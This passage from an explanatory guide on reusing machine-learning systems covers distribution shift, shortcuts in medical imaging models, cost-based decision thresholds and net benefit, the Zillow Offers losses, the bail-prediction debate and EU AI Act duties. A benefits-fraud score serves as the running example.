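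Skin tone was only part of the problem. All three models improved when Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases, though none got back to its original score. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, later tried to separate the effects of disease and skin tone. They trained a model on cancer images and measured its balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy in each category, averaged across categories. It scored 0.62 on familiar cancer images and 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections, where guessing would score about 0.14. On the full DDI dataset of 656 images, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.14, and the group with the lightest skin scored worst.

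The comparison is rough, because the two parts used different tasks and each skin-tone group had at most 77 test images. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found a consistent skin-tone gap, with an AUROC of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. An adopter should check both the skin tones and the diseases in the training data, and a clinic that mostly sees rashes should probably start with the list of diseases.

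### When the same facts mean something else

Concept shift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*). Suppose a new law requires students to send the benefits agency a tenancy agreement. A student's claim form looks the same as it did last month, but a claim that used to be complete now lacks a document.

The agency can't detect the change from the incoming data. It sees the errors only when staff check what happened to recent claims. Reweighting can't help, because every old label follows the old rule. Recalibration can correct a change that raises everyone's risk by a similar amount, but this one affects only students. The agency has to retrain the model on claims decided under the new law, or add the new rule by hand.

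Differences in how people record outcomes have the same effect. Zech and colleagues labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the labels at the other two sites were stricter. Identical images from different sites could therefore have different labels. This may explain part of Mount Sinai's very high pneumonia prevalence, though its patients were also sicker, and many were too unstable to go to the radiology department. An adopter should ask how the provider defined a positive case before attributing a drop in accuracy to the model.

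### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Sometimes an organisation learns the outcome only for people it treated in a certain way. A bank, for example, learns whether borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It differs from the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma, where treatment changed the outcome, because here the outcome is missing.

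Let *S* = 1 for people whose outcome *Y* was recorded. Training then estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1). This equals P(*Y* | *X*) only if people with recorded outcomes have the same distribution of *Y* as everyone else with the same *X*.

The agency's closed fraud investigations are selective in this way. Suppose investigators open 200 cases a month, mostly after tip-offs, and find 60 of the 100 frauds. A model trained on those cases learns which reported claimants are fraudulent, but it has no examples of the 40 frauds that nobody reported, which may look quite different. The recalibration from 30% to 1% depends on the frauds investigators find resembling the ones they miss, so it can't be trusted here. If the agency instead adds all the uninvestigated claims to the training data as "not fraud", it trains the model to classify the 40 missed frauds as honest.

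An adopter may not notice a gap in the training data, because the test data has the same gap. A sign of the gap is an outcome column in the records that is blank for most people or filled in by default.

Reweighting can help if investigators look into at least some claims of every kind. If they investigate one in ten large claims and one in a hundred small ones, each investigated large claim should count ten times and each small one a hundred times. The method fails if they never investigate small claims, or if they choose claims based on hunches that the data doesn't record. The agency would then have to investigate some claims at random.

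Selective labels also affect the DDI results. Every lesion in the dataset had a biopsy, and doctors rarely biopsy a spot that looks harmless. The benign images are therefore unusually hard to tell from cancer, as Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge. This probably explains some of the fall in AUROC, and the models might do better on the ordinary moles seen in a clinic.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If the agency's fraud files all passed through the investigation unit's scanner, a model could identify them by file type. It would score almost perfectly on old files but be useless on new claims, which have not been through that scanner.

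The hospital X-rays contained a shortcut of this kind. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right was one clue, but most parts of the image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital. Because pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai, ranking patients by hospital alone predicted the diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled data.

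To test whether the pneumonia models exploited this, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
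| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the models scored higher on images from their own hospitals but did no better in Indiana. The Indiana estimates are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the rise in the middle column is clear. The first row also shows that a developer who knows about a shortcut can fix it by resampling the data until the shortcut no longer predicts the outcome.

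That repair is impossible when every positive case comes from one source. Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on such data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reproduced their approach with two datasets in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The first dataset combined 112,120 NIH X-rays without COVID-19 and 408 positive ones, which other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. The second took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, but from separate collections. Models trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset.

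The team then looked for the cause. Simpler models had the same problem. Some positive labels came from laboratory tests, and the lungs of those patients might look normal, so the team checked for concept shift by counting only the images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the gap remained. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the left-or-right markers and the edges of the picture. To confirm that the markers mattered, the team swapped them between images. For one patient without COVID-19, the predicted probability of the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50% when the X-ray received the marker from a positive image.

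A shortcut usually shows up as a near-perfect score on the provider's test followed by a sharp fall elsewhere. But some shortcuts work in the new setting too. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as old ones. A detector relying on such clues could pass an outside test without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend examining what a model relies on as well as testing it on outside data.

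Later researchers built tools to find shortcuts in a dataset before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This suggests that careful curation may help, although a dataset can pass both checks and still contain other shortcuts.

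Both X-ray studies used a network design called DenseNet-121, which is small by current standards, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. But the lesson about pooling data from unlike sources doesn't depend on the design.

### When equally good models behave differently

Suppose every self-employed claimant in the agency's old data used a paper form and nobody else did. One model could rely on employment status and another on the type of form, and both would get the same score on the old test. Once everyone applies online, the two models would make different predictions for self-employed claimants. The training data gives no reason to prefer either model, so which one the developer gets could depend on the random numbers used to start training.

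Underspecification means that a good model and a bad one score equally well, so the developer may get either. It differs from a shortcut, where the training data rewards the wrong pattern.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines those random choices. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the altered ones.

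They found the same thing in medical systems. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but varied more on a camera type missing from the training data. Two of the copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

Another experiment used a model that predicts kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospital staff order extra blood tests at unusual hours for patients they are worried about, so the timing of a test is a clue to risk, but it also depends on local routine. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to kidney injury. Performance fell by different amounts in different copies of the model. Most of the changed decisions also involved different patients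 or times from one copy to the next.

An adopter might notice underspecification when a provider sends an update with the same advertised accuracy and the local results change. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating such test results as facts about one trained model, not about its design. An adopter should therefore test the exact version it will use and retest after each update. To choose between equally accurate models, the developer needs cases on which they disagree, preferably from the new setting, and can then keep the model that handles them best. Reweighting or recalibrating won't help with this choice.

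### Four checks

An adopter can begin by comparing each field's average, range, share of missing values and category frequencies in the training data with those in its own recent cases. If the provider won't share the training data, it may still share these summary statistics. A field that is missing in 2% of the training cases and 40% of the recent ones deserves attention before anyone runs a model.

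Next, the adopter can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The adopter mixes, for example, 5,000 of each, labels them by origin, trains the classifier on some and tests it on the rest. The higher the classifier's AUROC, the more the two sets differ. The fields it relies on most are the first ones to check. The adopter can also use its output to reweight the old cases. If the two groups are equal in size and the classifier gives an old case probability *q* of being new, that case's weight is *q* / (1 − *q*).

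A third check is for empty regions, which are combinations of facts that never occur in the training data. Comparing the data one field at a time can easily miss them. For example, the old claims may include many people under 25 and many people with a disability pension, but nobody under 25 with a disability pension. The adopter can count the training cases in each important combination, or measure how far each new case lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. A person should decide cases in empty regions without using the score.

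The last check is to measure accuracy separately for each subgroup, which requires known outcomes. A pooled figure can be badly misleading. When Zech and colleagues trained a model on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, its AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test images but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The pooled figure was higher because the model could tell the hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor who works in one of them.

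Subgroup figures are often imprecise. The first version of DDI had 48 cancers on the darkest skin, so each one changed the measured sensitivity by about two percentage points. An adopter should report the number of true cases beside each figure and avoid drawing strong conclusions from small differences between subgroups.

### What the checks can miss

The first three checks compare inputs, but a difference in inputs may not make the model perform worse. Networks could identify which hospital almost every X-ray came from, yet the NIH model's AUROC was 0.750 on images from its own hospital and 0.725 on images from Indiana, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy can even rise if the new setting has a larger share of cases that are easy for the model.

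In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how often such alarms mislead. They compared 15 existing shift detectors on 14 datasets, using TabPFN and TabICL, two general-purpose models for data in tables. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. On Adult Income, a standard dataset about people's earnings, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, but 12 of the 15 detectors raised the alarm every time.

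They also built a detector, CALD, meant to flag only harmful shifts. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to reverse its predictions on a new batch of cases while staying correct on old cases with known answers. If the new batch resembles the old cases, these goals conflict and the model gets worse on the old cases. If the batch is very different, the model can do both, and CALD flags a shift.

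The table shows how often CALD and a simpler detector, which measures the distance to the nearest training cases, raised the alarm on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Distance detector | CALD on TabPFN | CALD on TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
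| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | −8.9 | 95% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | −12.4 | 10% | 100% | 99% |

CALD had the best balance of all the methods, but it still raised false alarms on the diabetes and bank data and, on TabPFN, missed most of the harmful shift in the tissue slides. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no detector of this type can track harm perfectly, because the model's accuracy depends on how many new cases fall where it makes mistakes, and those areas can't be identified from the inputs alone.

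The opposite failure, in which the check passes but the model doesn't work, is more dangerous. In a pure concept shift, the inputs stay the same while the correct answers for them change, so a check on the inputs can't detect it. Nguyen and colleagues exclude this case from CALD's scope. The benefits agency's plan has the same weakness because it would apply the model to the same claims, with the same fields. A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones would do no better than chance, and the agency could take this as proof that the training data fits the new task, although the model has never learned anything about fraud. Input checks are worth running because they take little effort and can reveal obvious gaps, but showing that the system works requires cases with known outcomes.

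### Whether more training data removes the problem

Some evidence suggests that these failures come from small, narrow datasets, and that models trained on enough varied data will cope with new settings. Tjiu and Lu found that the pooled AUROC of skin-lesion systems rose from about 0.83 in studies from 2020 and 2021 to about 0.89 in those from 2024 and 2025. Rikhye and colleagues tested a model that was first trained on a huge collection from the web and then on 194,461 skin images. It performed fairly well on patients' own photographs, although the skin images came mainly from clinicians. In the 2018 pneumonia study, the model trained on data from two hospitals had a higher AUROC in Indiana (0.815) than the models trained on data from one (0.725 and 0.756), although with so few cases this could be chance.

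Broad training reduces the gaps but does not eliminate them. Kunwor and colleagues compared their cancer-trained model with three others trained on far more varied images.

| Model | Earlier training | Familiar cancer images | Mostly other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | Skin cancer images | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| DermLIP | Many skin diseases, with text | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| MONET | Many skin diseases, with text | 0.52 | 0.34 |
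| DINOv3 | General photographs | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The broader models also got worse, but by less, and DINOv3 beat the cancer model on the unfamiliar conditions without any special training in dermatology. The two test sets had different categories, so the drops are approximate. AUROC also fell in Tjiu and Lu's systematic review, from 0.90 in specialist clinics to 0.85 in community care and 0.81 on smartphone images.

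TabPFN and TabICL, two models for tabular data, give a harder test because they learned from millions of artificial datasets. Accuracy still fell by 7.4 to 83.5 points on seven of the 14 datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used. They also tried a version of TabPFN trained on data that changes over time. Every shift that had been harmful remained so, and accuracy got worse on three datasets.

Making the model and its training data larger doesn't eliminate underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their photograph experiment with a larger model first trained on about 300 million images. Its copies were more accurate on altered photographs, but their accuracy still varied far more on those than on ordinary ones. That was in 2020, and newer models may vary less. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding data doesn't necessarily help with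 shortcuts. Data from a second hospital with a different rate of disease can introduce a shortcut that the first hospital's data didn't have.

Many developers haven't collected varied training data. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a 2026 review, found that mainstream skin-lesion models still rely heavily on a few public archives that contain few images of dark skin.

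Broad training does seem to make a model easier to adapt to a new setting. Kunwor and colleagues got DermLIP's score on the unfamiliar conditions to 0.41 with only ten labelled examples of each category, while the cancer model stayed at 0.19. Rikhye and colleagues added training cases of the rarer diseases and retrained only the last layer of their model. Its accuracy rose to 86% on clinicians' photographs and 84% on patients', about the same as when they retrained the whole model.

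A small, well-chosen set of local cases can be more useful than a large amount of data from elsewhere, if someone has established the right outcome for each case.

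## Working out how accurate the system must be when more is at stake

To judge whether a system is good enough, the adopter needs to compare its error rate, measured on local cases, with a standard based on how much harm each kind of error does. The adopter can work out this standard before running any tests, and sometimes that is enough to rule out a plan.

### From the cost of errors to a threshold

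Let *p* be the probability that a case is a true case. Let C(false flag) be the cost of acting on a case that isn't one, and C(missed case) the cost of leaving a true case alone. If someone acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false flag). If nobody acts, it is *p* × C(missed case). The two are equal when:

*p* = C(false flag) / (C(false flag) + C(missed case))

The action threshold is the probability above which acting is the better choice. It depends only on how bad it is to act wrongly compared with wrongly failing to act, so the adopter doesn't have to put a figure on either error. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, point out that people often use 50% by default, although few tasks have errors that are equally bad.

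Suppose the benefits agency thinks an unnecessary letter is one tenth as bad as a missed document. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%, so the agency should write even to claimants who have probably sent everything. If it thinks stopping an honest person's payments is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold for suspension is 9/10, so it should suspend payments only when it is at least 90% sure of fraud.

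A missed case should count only for the harm that acting would have prevented. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect, so the threshold for treatment is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, suspending a fraudster's payments stops future losses but doesn't recover money already spent, so the agency shouldn't count the whole sum stolen as the cost of a missed fraud.

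The formula applies to calibrated probabilities of the outcome being decided on. A score of 0.9 from the agency's present model means that a document is probably missing, so the agency can't compare it with a 90% threshold for fraud. Poor calibration can also make a model worthless even if it ranks cases well. Vickers and colleagues cite a model for deciding which men needed a prostate biopsy that did worse than giving all of them a biopsy, because it underestimated their risk of cancer. An adopter that doesn't trust the probabilities can use the method in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which is to fix the two costs, try different cut-offs on cases with known outcomes, and keep the cut-off with the lowest expected cost.

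### Net benefit

The same cost ratio gives a single figure for how much good a system does. For *n* cases:

net benefit = (true flags − false flags × *p* / (1 − *p*)) / *n*

Here *p* is the action threshold, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the harm of one false flag, measured in missed cases. Vickers and colleagues compare this ratio to the exchange rate a wine importer uses to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

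The table applies the formula to the agency's 10,000 monthly claims. It keeps the untested assumption that the model detects fraud with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

| | Letters | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 2,700 | 90 |
| False flags | 700 | 990 |
| Cost of a false flag, in missed cases | 0.1 | 9 |
| Net benefit of using the model | (2,700 − 70) / 10,000 = 0.263 | (90 − 8,910) / 10,000 = −0.882 |
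| Net benefit of flagging everyone | 0.230 | −8.900 |
| Net benefit of flagging nobody | 0 | 0 |

Using the model to choose which claimants to write to is as good as finding 2,630 missing documents a month with no unnecessary letters. Writing to every claimant would be as good as finding 2,300 that way, so the model adds the equivalent of 330 documents a month.

Using the model for suspensions is much worse than doing nothing. It does as much harm as missing 8,820 frauds, in an agency that has 100 a month. The harm could be greater, because this figure assumes that fraudulent claims lack documents more often than others. If they don't, the model catches 34 fraudsters and flags 3,366 honest people, and the net benefit falls to −3.026.

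Catching 90 frauds outweighs the harm of wrongful suspensions only if there are fewer than ten of them. Ten out of 9,900 honest claimants is about 0.1%, so at 90% sensitivity the specificity would have to exceed about 99.9%, and proving that would take a great many test cases. Raising the cut-off would not relax the standard, because if the model then caught only 50 frauds, it could wrongly flag at most five people. Net benefit is positive only when the positive predictive value is higher than the action threshold. The agency therefore needs a positive predictive value above 90%, and under its own optimistic assumption it has 8%.

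The two columns can't be compared, because one counts documents and the other counts frauds. Millard and colleagues show more generally that net benefit can rank models at one threshold, but that comparing or averaging it across thresholds requires further assumptions.

### Who sets the cost ratio

Choosing a ratio of nine to one is a judgement about people's lives, and a data team has no special authority to make it. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue, partly from 15 years of experience with applied machine learning in government and public policy, that the data scientist should lay out the options and their consequences and stakeholders should choose. But "stakeholders" is vague, and a fraud department and a claimants' charity would choose very different ratios. In a public agency, the decision should probably belong to whoever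 is publicly accountable for benefits policy, after hearing from both investigators and claimants who have lost payments. The provider shouldn't decide, because a ratio that favours its product also helps to sell it.

The staff who use a score may weigh errors differently from the people who set the ratio. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the explanation that judges who follow a recommendation risk less blame if the decision turns out badly. A recommendation to suspend payments could similarly make benefits staff readier to act on weak evidence.

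People don't have to agree on an exact ratio if every reasonable ratio leads to the same conclusion. The next table varies the ratio for suspensions and keeps the number of flags the same.

| Badness of a wrongful suspension, in missed frauds | Action threshold | Net benefit of using the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.090 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.288 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.882 |
| 20 | 95% | −1.971 |

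Suspending flagged claimants does more good than harm only if a wrongful suspension is less than one eleventh as bad as a missed fraud. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio, so the agency can reject the plan without settling whether a wrongful suspension is three or twenty times as bad. The agency doesn't need an exact ratio for the letters either. Using the model is the best of the three options as long as an unnecessary letter is between about 0.05 and 3.9 times as bad as a missed document. The agency should write to everyone if the ratio is below that range, and to nobody if it is above.

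With a calibrated score, the adopter would also move the cut-off each time the ratio changed. A decision curve plots the resulting net benefits. Vickers and colleagues warn that researchers often misuse the curve by finding the thresholds where their model does best and then recommending those thresholds. The adopter should agree on a reasonable range first. For example, Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a cancer risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy, so they don't plot the curve beyond 20%. If the best option changes within the agreed range, they would usually call the model's benefit unproven, or limit the model to settings where a narrower range applies.

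Net benefit adds up harms as if nine small injustices could cancel out one large gain. It also counts every wrongful suspension the same, although a claimant with savings can wait for a correction far more easily than one without, and it leaves out any duty to give reasons. A positive net benefit is therefore necessary for approving the new use, but not sufficient.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, shows visitors estimates of what homes are worth. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes to resell, and began using its estimates as a basis for cash purchases. If an estimate is 5% too high, a curious neighbour loses nothing, but a company that pays that price may lose its whole profit on the resale.

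Errors that cancel out on average can still be expensive if sellers are free to refuse an offer. Suppose a company offers its estimated value for each of 100 houses, all worth $300,000. Half of the estimates are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low, so the average error is zero. If the owners know what their houses are worth, only those with high offers accept, and the company buys 50 houses and overpays by $750,000 in total. Real owners are less certain of the value, so the effect is weaker, but error rates for all homes can still understate the errors on the homes a company buys.

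The prediction target had changed too. An estimate for people browsing homes gives today's value, but a company that resells homes needs to know what they will sell for later. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow found it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying service and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the book value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Its home-buying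 business lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The business also needed a lot of capital, and a lack of capacity to renovate and resell homes had delayed sales. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the loss came from the estimates. But Zillow paid for its own mistakes and could see them in its accounts within months. If the benefits agency suspends honest people, those people bear the cost, and the agency's accounts may even show a saving.

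### Comparing the system with present practice

Flagging nobody is a useful minimum standard, but most organisations already do something about the problem. In the earlier example, the agency's investigators open 200 cases a month and find 60 of the 100 frauds. If they stop payments only after confirming a fraud, and we ignore the burden of being investigated, their work has a net benefit of 60 / 10,000, or 0.006. A model that catches 90 frauds would do better only if it wrongly suspended no more than three people a month, a specificity of about 99.97%.

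The agency might instead use the score to choose whom to investigate. If it investigated 200 of the 1,080 flagged claims at random instead of following tip-offs, it would find about 17 frauds rather than 60. The 200 highest-scoring claims might contain more. De Unánue and Sobrino recommend measuring this as the share of true cases among the top *k* that staff have time to handle, because a model's overall accuracy includes many cases on which nobody will act.

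De Unánue and Sobrino also argue that a model "does not need to be perfect" and only has to improve on what the organisation does now. They mention a system for reducing jail stays before trial, which its developers compared with the rule court services already used to set priorities. Without such a comparison, critics can keep raising the standard and no system will ever meet it. De Unánue and Sobrino say many organisations resist describing their present practice because it is often embarrassing.

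It is fair to compare the model with current practice, but there are usually other alternatives. A short checklist or more staff might work better than either, and an adopter that compares only the model and current practice would miss those options.

### The dispute over predicting what people will do

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made a strong case for algorithms in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by comparing one with judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. In their simulation, following the algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

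The comparison is difficult because of selective labels: the records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the people lenient judges release provide evidence about some of the people strict judges jail.

The first result doesn't depend on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If an algorithm jails the same number of people and the released ones commit fewer crimes, it has made fewer errors of both kinds. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve this while also reducing racial disparities. These findings matter because judges may care more about violent crime or racial inequality than about the total number of crimes.

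In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They tested eight such systems, used for bail, child protection, hiring, lending and similar decisions, against seven objections and found concrete or partial evidence for every objection in all eight. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise.

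Some of Wang and colleagues' objections concern problems covered earlier, such as proxy targets and distribution shift. Others apply even to a model that predicts well. Kleinberg and other researchers had argued that many policy problems need only a prediction, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case like this, because decisions affect the people they are about, while carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Setting a higher bail, for example, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Prediction also focuses attention on whom to jail, when helping defendants get to court might work better.

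Wang and colleagues also object that people often can't challenge a prediction. Their example is close to the benefits agency's plan. In 2013, the Netherlands introduced an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, and they report that it led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data. The scandal eventually brought down the government.

The best defence of algorithms is that human decisions have many of the same faults. Judges also make predictions, often badly, and can't fully explain how. Refusing an algorithm leaves their errors in place. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with little or no legal expertise predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. In *The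 limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants didn't learn after each answer whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such immediate feedback.

The best counterargument is that a gain in a simulation may disappear once real officials use the system. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 hearings, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score calculated from a defendant's age and criminal history. The judge agreed with the recommendation slightly more often after seeing it, but the rate of wrong decisions didn't change. Following the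 score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, with more cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble.

This shows that an adopter can't assume the gains Kleinberg and colleagues reported will appear elsewhere, though it doesn't refute their results, since their algorithm was more sophisticated. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

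The two sides disagree less about what to do next than their titles suggest. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education (the first two had also worked on the bail study). They describe the algorithms as a "free lunch", but conclude that governments should develop and carefully evaluate more of them rather than immediately expand these ones. Wang and colleagues accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative also has serious faults.

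People still disagree about who has to produce the evidence, but Wang and colleagues have the better argument when the stakes are high. They would demand more justification from a public body than from a private firm, and more when the consequences are severe, when the decision imposes a burden, or when people can't go elsewhere. All four conditions apply to suspending benefits. A fraud score fits their definition only loosely, since it estimates something that has already happened, but a claimant who loses income because of a wrong score is in much the same position as a defendant who gets a wrong prediction. The agency, rather than the claimants, should therefore have to produce the evidence, by showing that its plan is better than what its investigators already do.

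## Finding out which explanations and legal duties the new use requires

Even an accurate system is unsuitable for a task if nobody can give the reasons that the task requires. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists this difficulty among the grounds for the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It is often impossible to find out why a system made a prediction, so it is hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly.

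### Four demands with one name

People use "explainability" for four different demands. Suppose an agency stops a woman's payments after a model flags her claim. She needs a reason she can dispute, for example that the rent on her form is twice the rent on her tenancy agreement. The case worker needs to see and check the records behind the flag before signing the decision. An auditor needs test results, version numbers and logs covering thousands of claims. The agency needs the maker's instructions, including what the model predicts and where nobody has tested it.

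| Demand | What it should allow the recipient to do | Main EU rules | Main US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the person affected | Correct or challenge the decision | AI Act, Article 86; GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Credit-denial notices; constitutional due process |
| A basis the professional can check | Disagree with the output on good grounds | AI Act, Article 14 | FDA guidance on clinical decision support |
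| Documentation for an auditor | Find out whether the system works and is lawful | AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 | SR 26-2 for banks; M-25-21 for federal agencies |
| Instructions for the adopter | Decide whether and how to use the system | AI Act, Articles 13 and 25 | SR 26-2, on vendors' models |

Meeting one demand doesn't meet the others. For example, an auditor can't calculate the model's error rate from a one-sentence reason, and a long technical file doesn't help the woman who has lost her income. A supplier may honestly say that a system is "explainable" but have a different demand in mind from the adopter's, so it is better to ask about each one separately.

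### How a new purpose turns an adopter into a provider

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems and lighter ones on organisations that only use them. Under Article 25, however, an organisation that changes a system's purpose can become its provider, even if it doesn't change the code.

The adopter should first establish the system's current intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases this purpose on the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. If these present the system as suitable for almost anything, its purpose includes high-risk uses. Excluding such uses in the terms of service has no effect if the provider's advertising promotes them. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, because only the EU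 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The next step is to check whether the new purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which names specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A separate rule covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

A use on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category if the system does no more than one of the following:

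- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by grade level can qualify, but software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" probably can't, because rating their usefulness is part of judging the case. No exemption covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, such as their reliability or behaviour.

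In the chapter on Annex III, the European Commission writes that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because a person's involvement can't change what the system is for. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight. That oversight can, however, help to show that a system's task is only preparatory.

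If the new purpose makes a system high-risk for the first time, Article 25(1)(c) makes the adopter its provider. Under Article 16, the adopter must then manage risks, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and register the system in an EU database. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself.

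The original maker stops being the provider of that particular system but still has to help the new one. The Act always required it to cooperate and share the necessary information, without explaining what that meant. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and made the duty more specific. Where the new provider needs them to comply, the maker must supply:

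- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The same regulation also lets authorities fine companies that breach these duties. The maker can still protect its trade secrets, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

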